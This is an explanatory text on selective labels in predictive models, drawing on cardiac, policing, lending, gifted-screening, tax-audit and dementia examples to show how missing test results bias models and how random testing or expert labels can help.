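At 10%, invisible disease makes up about 36% of all disease in the simulation. The predicted risk is then lowest, at about 32%, for traces in the middle of the range, and rises towards both ends. The model's AUC among untested patients drops below 0.5 when invisible disease reaches roughly 35% to 40% of the total, and is 0.38 at 70%. The reversal also requires selective testing. If doctors choose whom to test at random, the model stays better than chance even when 70% of the disease is invisible.

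Weighting the tested patients by their chance of a test, estimated from the trace alone, left the AUC at 0.38. Such weights change how much each kind of trace counts, but not the share of tested patients with that trace who are sick. When the weights also accounted for the warning sign, the AUC rose to 0.64, but a hospital can't calculate those weights if nobody recorded the sign. Training the model only on visible disease also gave an AUC of 0.64, although its predicted risks were less accurate because they left out the invisible cases.

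### Choosing a disease that the trace can show

Schubert and colleagues tried this remedy on real patients, using electrocardiograms from 18,909 people in Chongqing, China, all of whom later had their arteries imaged. The labels distinguish several forms of the disease, including unstable angina, which reduces blood flow without detectable damage to the heart muscle, so the electrocardiogram may look normal. The researchers trained a model for each form and applied the models to the untested American patients.

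| What the model learned to predict | AUC for that label, Chongqing | AUC for cardiac events, untested Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic change in the trace | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that change | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |

Among untested patients, 30.5% of the tenth that the blocked-artery model scored highest had a cardiac event, compared with 2.7% of the tenth it scored lowest. The order was reversed for the unstable angina model, with 5.7% in the highest tenth and 34.3% in the lowest.

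Selective testing may not be the only reason for that reversal. In the Chongqing data, every patient with a heart attack counted as a negative for unstable angina. The model could have learned to give low scores to traces that show a heart attack, which would make it rank cardiac events backwards in any population. Even among the catheterized Americans, its AUC for cardiac events was 0.402. The three models trained on stents and bypasses don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for the effect of selective testing.

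Even for those three, the comparison uses a different outcome as well as different patients. Cardiac events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, because many people with missed disease have no event within 30 days, and some events have other causes. If many of the events occur in frail patients with clear arteries, a model could correctly rank patients by their risk of blocked arteries and still score badly. The researchers got similar results when they counted only deaths, or only events with a raised troponin level, but those outcomes can have other causes too.

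The study also doesn't show a disparity between groups, since it reports results for all untested patients together. The mechanism could create one if disease more often leaves the trace normal in one group, or if doctors test that group only when symptoms are severe. Researchers would have to repeat the follow-up for each group to find out.

### Treating agreement among experts as a label

Weighting can't help with patients whom doctors never test, but doctors may have good reason not to test them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose to learn from such decisions:

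1. Train a model on everyone to predict the expert's decision, P(*T* = 1 | *X*). No labels are missing here, because the records show every decision.
2. If an untested person's chance of a test was below 5%, store the person as a negative.
3. Train the risk model on these people and the tested ones, with weights if needed.

This is a more cautious version of coding all untested people as negative. When experts disagree about similar cases, the label stays missing.

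The researchers tried the method on calls about 47,305 children to the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline. The outcome was whether the county removed the child from home within two years, which they could see only for calls that led to an investigation. The extra labels made almost no difference to accuracy because call workers rarely agreed strongly that a call needed no investigation.

The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. The model with the extra labels now did clearly better on a test set that included the dismissed calls. This confirms that the method can pass on expert knowledge, but it can't show whether real experts should be trusted, because the researchers made the simulated ones always right.

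The main objection is that experts can share a blind spot. In the earlier example of a heart condition that doctors recognise only by chest pain, the method would label everyone without chest pain as healthy, including the 150 sick people whose only symptom is tiredness.

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) measured the harm done when experts share a bias, using real emergency patients' vital signs and 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority care. Their version of the method also checks whether apparent agreement comes from only one or two experts, by estimating how the predicted decision would change if each expert's cases counted slightly more.

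| Simulated bias | AUC, observed outcomes only | AUC, expert agreement added |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts dismiss every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts dismiss 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All experts dismiss every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method copies a decision only if experts make it at least 95% of the time, so it doesn't copy a prejudice that only some experts hold or that they apply inconsistently. It fails when a group is completely neglected, because the method then copies the neglect, and the hospital has no test results from that group that could expose the error.

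De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from the data whether the experts share knowledge or an error. They suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after adding the experts' labels. In the simulation, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points when all the experts dismissed every woman, and by 10 to 21 points in the less extreme cases. A large shift is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias, because the gap should also change if the experts are correcting a bad label.

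### What might have happened after a cardiac arrest

Researchers can ask experts for their views instead of inferring them from past decisions. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, did this for patients who were in a coma after doctors restarted their hearts. Of 2,391 such patients at one American hospital, 620 woke up and survived to discharge, and 340 remained unresponsive or became brain-dead. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The share of all patients who could have recovered is somewhere between 26% and 86%, depending on how many of these 1,431 would have recovered with continued treatment.

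The researchers recruited 38 specialists from several countries. In video sessions, groups of three or four reviewed a patient's history, brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving if treatment had continued, choosing one of seven ranges from zero to more than 50%. The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time, or about 43 minutes per patient.

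A 1% chance of recovery is a common threshold in decisions about life support. For 36% of the patients, every expert put the chance below 1%, and for 16% every expert put it at 1% or more. The experts disagreed about the remaining 48%. When the same experts reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers barely changed, so most of the disagreement probably reflects real differences of opinion rather than carelessness.

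Predictions for patients with unknown outcomes depend heavily on how those outcomes are handled in training. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, trained models using ten different methods. One left these patients out, another assumed that none would have recovered, and others used the experts' estimates. Among patients with known outcomes, all ten models had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93. Among the rest, the model trained on the assumption that nobody would have recovered gave 52% of patients a 1% or lower chance of recovery, while one trained on the most optimistic expert's estimates did so for only 0.6%. For about one patient in five, at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%.

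### Scoring a model against outcomes and opinions

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* proposes two scores, one for patients with known outcomes and one for everyone else. It covers 2,497 patients, of whom 1,068 had known outcomes. Three to five experts gave estimates for each of the other 1,429 patients, and they disagreed about the 1% threshold in 686 cases.

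The researchers trained a neural network to minimise

(error on known outcomes) + *λ* × (average squared difference from the experts' mean estimate).

The number *λ* controls how closely the network follows the experts. A second setting gives extra weight to patients known not to have recovered. For patients with known outcomes, the researchers report AUC and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome; lower is better). For the other patients, they report how far the predictions were from the experts' mean estimate.

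| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

AUC alone gives a hospital no reason to prefer any of these models, but the first gives patients with unknown outcomes far higher chances of recovery than the experts do, and the other two give poor probabilities for patients with known outcomes. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so predicting 68% for each of them would give a Brier score of 0.218, better than either model that used the experts. The third model comes close to the experts partly because it gives nearly everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients for whom every expert saw a chance above 1%.

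The two scores conflict because the network must give the same prediction to patients with the same features. It used only nine features, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. The experts had also seen brain scans and recordings of brain activity, which may explain why they rated patients with unknown outcomes so much lower. The experts may also have been too pessimistic. The study can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers treat the experts' estimates as evidence of what experts believe rather than as true outcomes.

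### When follow-up and experts miss the same people

Follow-up and expert review tend to go wrong for different reasons. A heart attack can happen whether or not a doctor expected it, so later events can contradict a belief that all doctors share. But later events reveal little about a disease that causes damage slowly, and nothing about how a patient would have fared if life support had continued. Experts can judge both kinds of case, but their errors are harder to detect.

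Elmer and colleagues note that the experts knew the patients had died. The experts had also trained in a system where withdrawing treatment makes a pessimistic forecast come true. Those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those who worked elsewhere, though they may just have been less uncertain. As a check, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, and the experts rated their chances as good. That was a fairly easy test, because the summaries covered the whole hospital stay up to discharge. It also can't show whether experts recognise patients who would have recovered if given more time.

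Some studies follow patients in places where law or custom discourages doctors from withdrawing life support. These studies use observed outcomes instead of opinions, but doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

Neglect can affect both follow-up records and expert reviews. People who distrust a hospital or can't afford to return may go elsewhere or die at home, and a hospital that relies on its own files will count them as having had no event. If staff wrote down little about these patients' symptoms, an expert panel will have little information to judge from. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 untested patients, 100 of whom have heart disease that doctors missed.

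| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with missed disease | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, have a cardiac event | 30 | 30 |
| Events the hospital learns of | 27 | 15 |
| Missed cases that experts recognise from the files | 60 | 20 |

Both checks wrongly suggest that doctors miss fewer cases in the second group, when they actually miss the same number in both. A national death register would recover some of the lost events, but not the symptoms that nobody wrote down. In the cardiac arrest data, the hospital's records didn't reliably show patients' race, so the researchers couldn't check whether doctors had given up on some racial groups sooner, or whether the experts had judged those groups differently.

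## Collecting the labels that were never recorded

Later events and expert opinions are substitutes for a test that nobody ordered, but a hospital could also order the test. Ordering it matters more once doctors use a model to decide whom to test, because their decisions then determine which labels the next version of the model learns from.

### How a gap in testing grows

In the two-group example, the hospital has 750 tests a year, and 200 people in each group are sick every year. The hospital now lets a model trained on last year's records direct half the tests, and the model sends them all to the group with more recorded disease. Doctors divide the rest as before, testing twice as many people in the first group as in the second. The results look good, so the next year the hospital lets the model direct four fifths of the tests.

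| | Before the model | First year with the model | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, first group | 500 | 625 | 700 |
| Tests, second group | 250 | 125 | 50 |
| Cases found, first group | 100 | 125 | 140 |
| Cases found, second group | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Detection rate, second group | 25% | 12.5% | 5% |

Recorded disease goes from twice as common in the first group to 14 times as common, although nobody's health has changed. The hospital finds 150 cases every year, so the problem isn't visible in its totals. The model even seems right, because it predicted more disease in the first group and doctors found more there.

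*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses such loops mathematically. In its model, a police officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in the first area and a black ball for every recorded crime in the second. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime.

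If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting numbers. If the rates differ, one colour takes over. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second area, even though it has just 52% of the crime.

This drift can take a very long time, though. If the areas start with equal records that never expire, a rough calculation shows that the second area's record must grow about 100 billion-fold before the officer visits it ten times as often as the first. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. One area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was getting nearly all of them.

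Residents' reports weaken the loop because they reach the police wherever the officer is. If reports count as much as the officer's own discoveries and match the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives that area 60% of the patrols, close to the correct share. But the Bogotá survey found that victims in some districts report crimes far less often than victims in others.

The paper's remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If the officer spends 90% of days in one area, the police delete 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. Let *p* be the share of visits to the first area, and *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> the crime rates. The chances that a day adds a lasting record are then

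first area: *p* × *λ*<sub>1</sub> × (1 − *p*)

second area: (1 − *p*) × *λ*<sub>2</sub> × *p*.

Both contain *p*(1 − *p*), so the records accumulate in proportion to the true crime rates. This method is related to inverse-probability weighting and needs the same overlap. If the officer almost never visits one area, the police will delete nearly everything found in the other area and learn very little.

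The feedback loop persists without predictive software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* simulated 300 days in Baltimore and found similar feedback in hot-spots policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever recorded crime has been highest. Predictive software was more accurate and less biased on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods.

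### A lender that learns only from its own loans

In lending, a decision can also change the applicant. For instance, an approved applicant who repays gets a better credit score. Researchers call this performative prediction. They call a model stable if it is the best model for the population that results from using it. Retraining on the newest data leads to a stable model if people don't react too strongly, but the proof assumes that the lender sees everybody's outcome.

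*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go when a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it granted. In a version of the paper's example, all 100 applicants would repay. A feature *x* is 1 for ten of them and −1 for the other 90. The model predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*θx*</sup>), with *θ* between 0 and 3, and the lender approves anyone for whom *θx* is at least 0.

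If the lender knew every outcome, the best choice would be *θ* = 0, which gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying and approves them all. But if the lender starts with any positive *θ*, it approves only the ten. They all repay, so retraining raises *θ* to 3. The model now gives the ten a 95% chance of repaying and the other 90 a 5% chance. Those 90 never get loans, so the lender never collects the repayment data that could show the model is wrong.

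Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so selective labels alone cause the error. However, the example relies on an unusually rigid model. With one extra parameter for the overall repayment rate, the model could infer from the ten that everyone repays, which is correct only because the 90 happen to be just as reliable.

The proposed remedy uses real outcomes for approved applicants and a range of possible repayment chances for each refused one. Training then uses roughly whichever end of the range makes the model's error larger. To get the range, Valdrighi and colleagues limit how quickly the repayment chance can change with the features. Suppose 60% of approved applicants with a certain profile repay, and the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference in features. A refused applicant one unit away then has a repayment chance between 45% and 75%.

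They proved that this keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable one, but not that the model ever stops changing. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round, the average range for refused applicants narrowed to about eight percentage points over 400 rounds. The method ended closer to the stable model than every alternative they tried, including DCEM. A doubly robust method failed, perhaps because a fixed cutoff leaves some applicants with no chance of approval.

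The researchers gave their method the correct limit of 15 points. A real lender can't work out this limit from approved applicants alone, so in another experiment the researchers estimated it from a small set of applicants whom the simulated lender accepted at random.

### Testing every child for a gifted programme

A Florida school district collected missing labels on a much larger scale. Children needed an IQ of at least 130 to enter its gifted programme, or 116 if they came from a low-income family or were still learning English. But children generally took the IQ test only if a parent or teacher referred them. In 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test, which took less than an hour, and referred high scorers for the IQ test. Parents and teachers could still refer children, and the IQ thresholds stayed the same.

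*Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) compared about 40,000 third-graders from the two years before the change with about 38,000 from the two years after. In the table, the points due to screening are adjusted for an existing trend. The last column is a rough detection rate, equal to the later share minus those points.

| Children | Gifted before | Gifted after | Points due to screening | Share that referral would have found |
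|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | 0.7 | 91% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.9 | 67% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.7 | 53% |
| Low-income or learning English | 1.4% | 4.3% | 2.5 | 42% |
| All others | 5.1% | 6.6% | 0.6 | 91% |

A model trained on the earlier records would have overestimated how much less likely disadvantaged children are to be gifted. Of the children whom only screening found, 79% came from low-income families or were learning English. Only 29% had parents who spoke English as their main language, compared with 74% of those whom referral would have found. Among disadvantaged children, those whom referral missed had almost the same average IQ as those it would have found, but lower reading and maths scores. Adults seem to have overlooked bright children whose schoolwork was less impressive.

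The district cut funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the share of children identified as gifted had returned to its original level, which suggests that the increase came from the tests rather than from a lasting change in what teachers noticed. The true detection rates were probably lower than those in the table, because children who did badly on the screening test and weren't referred by an adult never took the IQ test.

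Testing everyone doesn't guarantee equal detection across groups. *Screening in High Schools to Identify, Evaluate, and Lower Depression Among Adolescents* describes a trial in which screening every student multiplied the odds of identifying depression symptoms by 8.6 for White students but only 2.6 for Black students. For symptoms that a later assessment confirmed, the increase was larger for Black students, at 4.2 times compared with 2.2 for White students, though the estimate for Black students has a wide margin of error.

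### Random tax audits

Tax agencies usually discover errors only in the returns they audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line, to measure how much tax people fail to report. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 of these audits to study how the agency selects people for ordinary ones. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to face an audit.

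To find out whether this reflected how much tax people underreport, they compared audit rates at the same level of underreporting, *k*:

P(*T* = 1 | *Y* = *k*, *A*) = P(*Y* = *k* | *T* = 1, *A*) × P(*T* = 1 | *A*) / P(*Y* = *k* | *A*).

Here *T* is an audit and *Y* is the amount underreported. The denominator describes everyone in the group, audited or not. Arnold and colleagues had to extrapolate the equivalent figure in the bail study, but random audits measure it directly. Among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, Black claimants had a higher audit rate than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

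The random audits also allowed the researchers to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants.

| How the agency chooses claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest true underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

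The IRS had concentrated on wrongly claimed credits, often for a child who didn't qualify. This focus missed people with substantial business income who hid so much of it that they appeared poor enough for the credit. They were disproportionately not Black and owed more. Returns with the highest true underreporting were short by $22,578 on average, compared with $9,595 for those with the most overclaimed credits. Ordinary audits are a poor source for this comparison because many examine only a few items on a return.

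Auditing business income costs more per case, so changing the target would also require a larger budget or fewer audits elsewhere. The head of the IRS confirmed the findings and promised changes, according to CSSP, an American social policy organisation.

### How many random tests are enough

Earlier we saw three hospitals with identical records, in which none, 150 or 300 of the 750 untested people were sick. If each hospital tested 100 of its untested people at random, the first would find no cases, the second about 20 and the third about 40. For the second hospital, those tests would replace a worst-case range of 5% to 80% with an estimate of 20%, give or take six points.

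Random tests are this informative because their only error is chance, which we can calculate. If a share *p* of a group is sick, the standard error after *n* random tests is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If 20% of the group is sick, the typical error from 300 random tests is 2.3 percentage points. The rate in the second group's routine records stayed 15 points too low no matter how many records there were. A correction might remove most of that bias. The table shows how many random tests it would take to get a typical error as small as the remaining bias.

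| Bias remaining in the routine records | Random tests needed to match them |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 8 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 3 points | 178 |
| 1 point | 1,600 |

A few hundred random tests are therefore more useful than any number of routine records, unless the hospital can correct those records to within about two or three points. It can't know whether it has done so without testing. But a few hundred tests are too few to train a model for a rare disease, because if 1% of people have it, 300 tests will find about three cases.

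The next decision is how to divide the tests between groups. Suppose a hospital has 9,000 patients from one group and 1,000 from another, and a fifth of each group is sick. The hospital can afford 400 random tests.

| Standard error, in percentage points | In proportion to size (360 and 40) | Equal numbers (200 and 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in larger group | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Rate in smaller group | 6.3 | 2.8 |
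| Difference between groups | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Rate among all patients | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Sampling at random from all patients is best for estimating the overall rate, but the hospital learns little about the smaller group. Testing equal numbers from each group makes the comparison between them much more precise. To get the overall rate from the equal samples, the hospital counts each tested person in the larger group as 45 patients and each in the smaller group as 5.

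A single sample goes out of date as patients and habits change. The alternative is exploration, which means always testing some cases that the model wouldn't recommend testing. In the two-year example, the hospital could set aside 50 random tests for each group. After the second year, the model would estimate the disease rate in the second group at 1%, so it would predict at most one case among those 50 people, but doctors would find about ten. New York's routine inspections similarly covered streets that nobody complained about.

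Exploration is easiest to justify when the test is cheap and harmless. A bank that explores must make some loans it expects to lose money on. A court would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous, which few judges would accept.

### Which missing label to reveal first

If labels are expensive, a developer may want to collect the most informative ones first. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies this choice for a model's tail risk, such as its average error on the worst 5% of cases. Tail risk is more likely than an overall average to reveal serious errors in a small group.

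The method first bounds tail risk by limiting how much the odds of the outcome can differ between people with and without labels who have the same features. It then ranks the missing labels by

(width of the possible risk) × (difference in error between the two possible outcomes) / (cost of the label).

Suppose the odds can differ by a factor of three and both labels cost the same. The example uses squared error and omits a cutoff the method applies to focus on large errors.

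| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, and rate among similar tested people | 50% | 10% |
| Possible risk | 25% to 75% | 4% to 25% |
| Error if healthy | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Error if sick | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Value of the label | 0.50 × 0 = 0 | 0.21 × 0.80 = 0.17 |

The first patient's outcome is more uncertain, but the model's error is the same whatever the outcome, so we would learn nothing about the model's accuracy by testing that patient.

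Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding about 55% of the labels. Revealing 16% of the hidden labels in ranked order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large errors, compared with 16% when the labels were chosen at random. When the model also retrained on the new labels, its tail risk was slightly lower than with random choice, but its average error was slightly higher.

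The ranking works poorly for completely neglected groups. If no tested person with certain features was sick, the method sets the possible risk for untested people with those features to exactly zero, however large a difference in odds it allows. It then assigns no value to their labels, so nobody collects them. A hospital that uses such a ranking should keep part of its budget for random tests.

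### Asking language models to reread the notes

Some labels may already exist in a form that nobody has counted. According to *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition*, the codes in American insurance claims identify only half of the older people classed as likely to have dementia in a linked survey. For some of the others, a doctor may have described symptoms without entering a code.

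Wang, Amariglio and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, used two language models to search 605,177 notes on 15,750 patients aged 65 or older with normal results on a memory or thinking test. One model picked out possible concerns about memory or thinking, and the second confirmed them. Judged against human readers on 500 passages, the models found 95.7% of the concerns, and 93.5% of the passages they marked were correct.

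The search found a concern in the notes of 13.8% of White patients, 19.9% of Black patients and 10.3% of Asian patients. Chance could explain these differences, because 95.5% of the patients were White. Patients in deprived neighbourhoods were less likely to have a concern on record, even after the researchers allowed for their illnesses and number of notes. These patients may have had fewer concerns, or doctors may have asked less often or written down less. A more accurate language model couldn't settle which explanation is right, because it can only find concerns that someone recorded.

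Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, looked for missed diagnoses in 288 emergency visits. All the patients had either returned and been admitted to hospital within 72 hours or moved to intensive care within a day of admission. Doctors judged that 39 cases involved a missed opportunity. Among the patients who returned, six language models found between 43% and 86% of these cases, but roughly four in five of the visits they flagged were false alarms. If doctors had read only the files selected by the best model for each type of visit, their reading time would have fallen from 24 hours to about 12, and they would have caught at least 80% of the missed diagnoses.

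The sample included 27 Black patients. At the overall rate, about four of them would have had a missed diagnosis, too few to compare the models' detection rates by race. Patients who went to a hospital outside the network or died at home could not enter the sample.

*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, suggests how much asking patients can add. The trial assigned nine Indianapolis clinics with 5,325 older patients, 55% of them Black, to three approaches. The trial's algorithm was a conventional machine learning model that searched existing records for signs of dementia.

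| Approach | New diagnoses of dementia or mild impairment within a year |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 12.4% |
| Algorithm that reads existing records | 10.3% |
| The same algorithm and a ten-question survey for patients | 15.4% |

The algorithm alone didn't increase diagnoses, and the difference between 10.3% and 12.4% could be due to chance. With the survey, the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher than under usual care, although only 20.7% of patients completed it. The trial counted diagnoses without checking them against an independent standard, so we can't tell from it how many of the extra diagnoses were correct.

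### Cost, consent and false alarms

The Florida screening ended because of its cost, which is the most common reason not to collect labels. But a hospital that only wants to know how many cases its doctors miss can screen a random sample of patients instead of everyone. The IRS similarly learns about all taxpayers from random audits, which make up about 2% of all its audits.

Those audits still burden people whom nobody suspects of anything. Low-income taxpayers usually don't receive their refunds until an audit ends. Sampling a neglected group more heavily puts more of this burden on that group, which is hard to defend unless its members benefit from the results.

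People can refuse a medical test, which leaves their labels missing. If a hospital invites a random sample and 20.7% take part, as in the Indianapolis survey, the worst-case range for the sample is still 79 percentage points wide. It is better to invite 300 people and spend the money on reaching them again, with translators and home visits if necessary, than to send 10,000 invitations that most people ignore. The Indianapolis researchers had permission to use patients' records without individual consent, but they still needed patients to agree to answer questions.

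False positives multiply when a hospital tests people at low risk. The Indianapolis survey detects 88% of people with dementia and correctly clears 76% of those without it. Among 1,000 people, 120 of whom have dementia, it would flag 106 correctly and 211 wrongly. A hospital should therefore confirm a positive result before storing it as a label. To estimate only the prevalence, it can correct for known errors:

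true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The survey flags 31.7% of these people, and the formula returns the correct 12%. But *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health‐care data* warns that such tools may work differently across racial, educational and language groups. If the survey correctly cleared only 70% of healthy people in one group, the same correction would give 20% instead of 12%, and the hospital would go from undercounting cases to overcounting them.

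Overdiagnosis is harder to correct, because the test result is right but the disease would never have harmed the person. If a hospital stores such cases as positives, its model will learn to find more of them. The hospital could instead label only disease that needs treatment as positive. Extra testing also calls for care, since Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared emergency shifts and found that extra heart tests helped only patients at high predicted risk.

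*Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults* reports that nearly 40% of older Americans who meet the criteria for dementia have no recorded diagnosis, but describes universal screening as controversial. Screening everyone is justified only if patients benefit from an earlier diagnosis.
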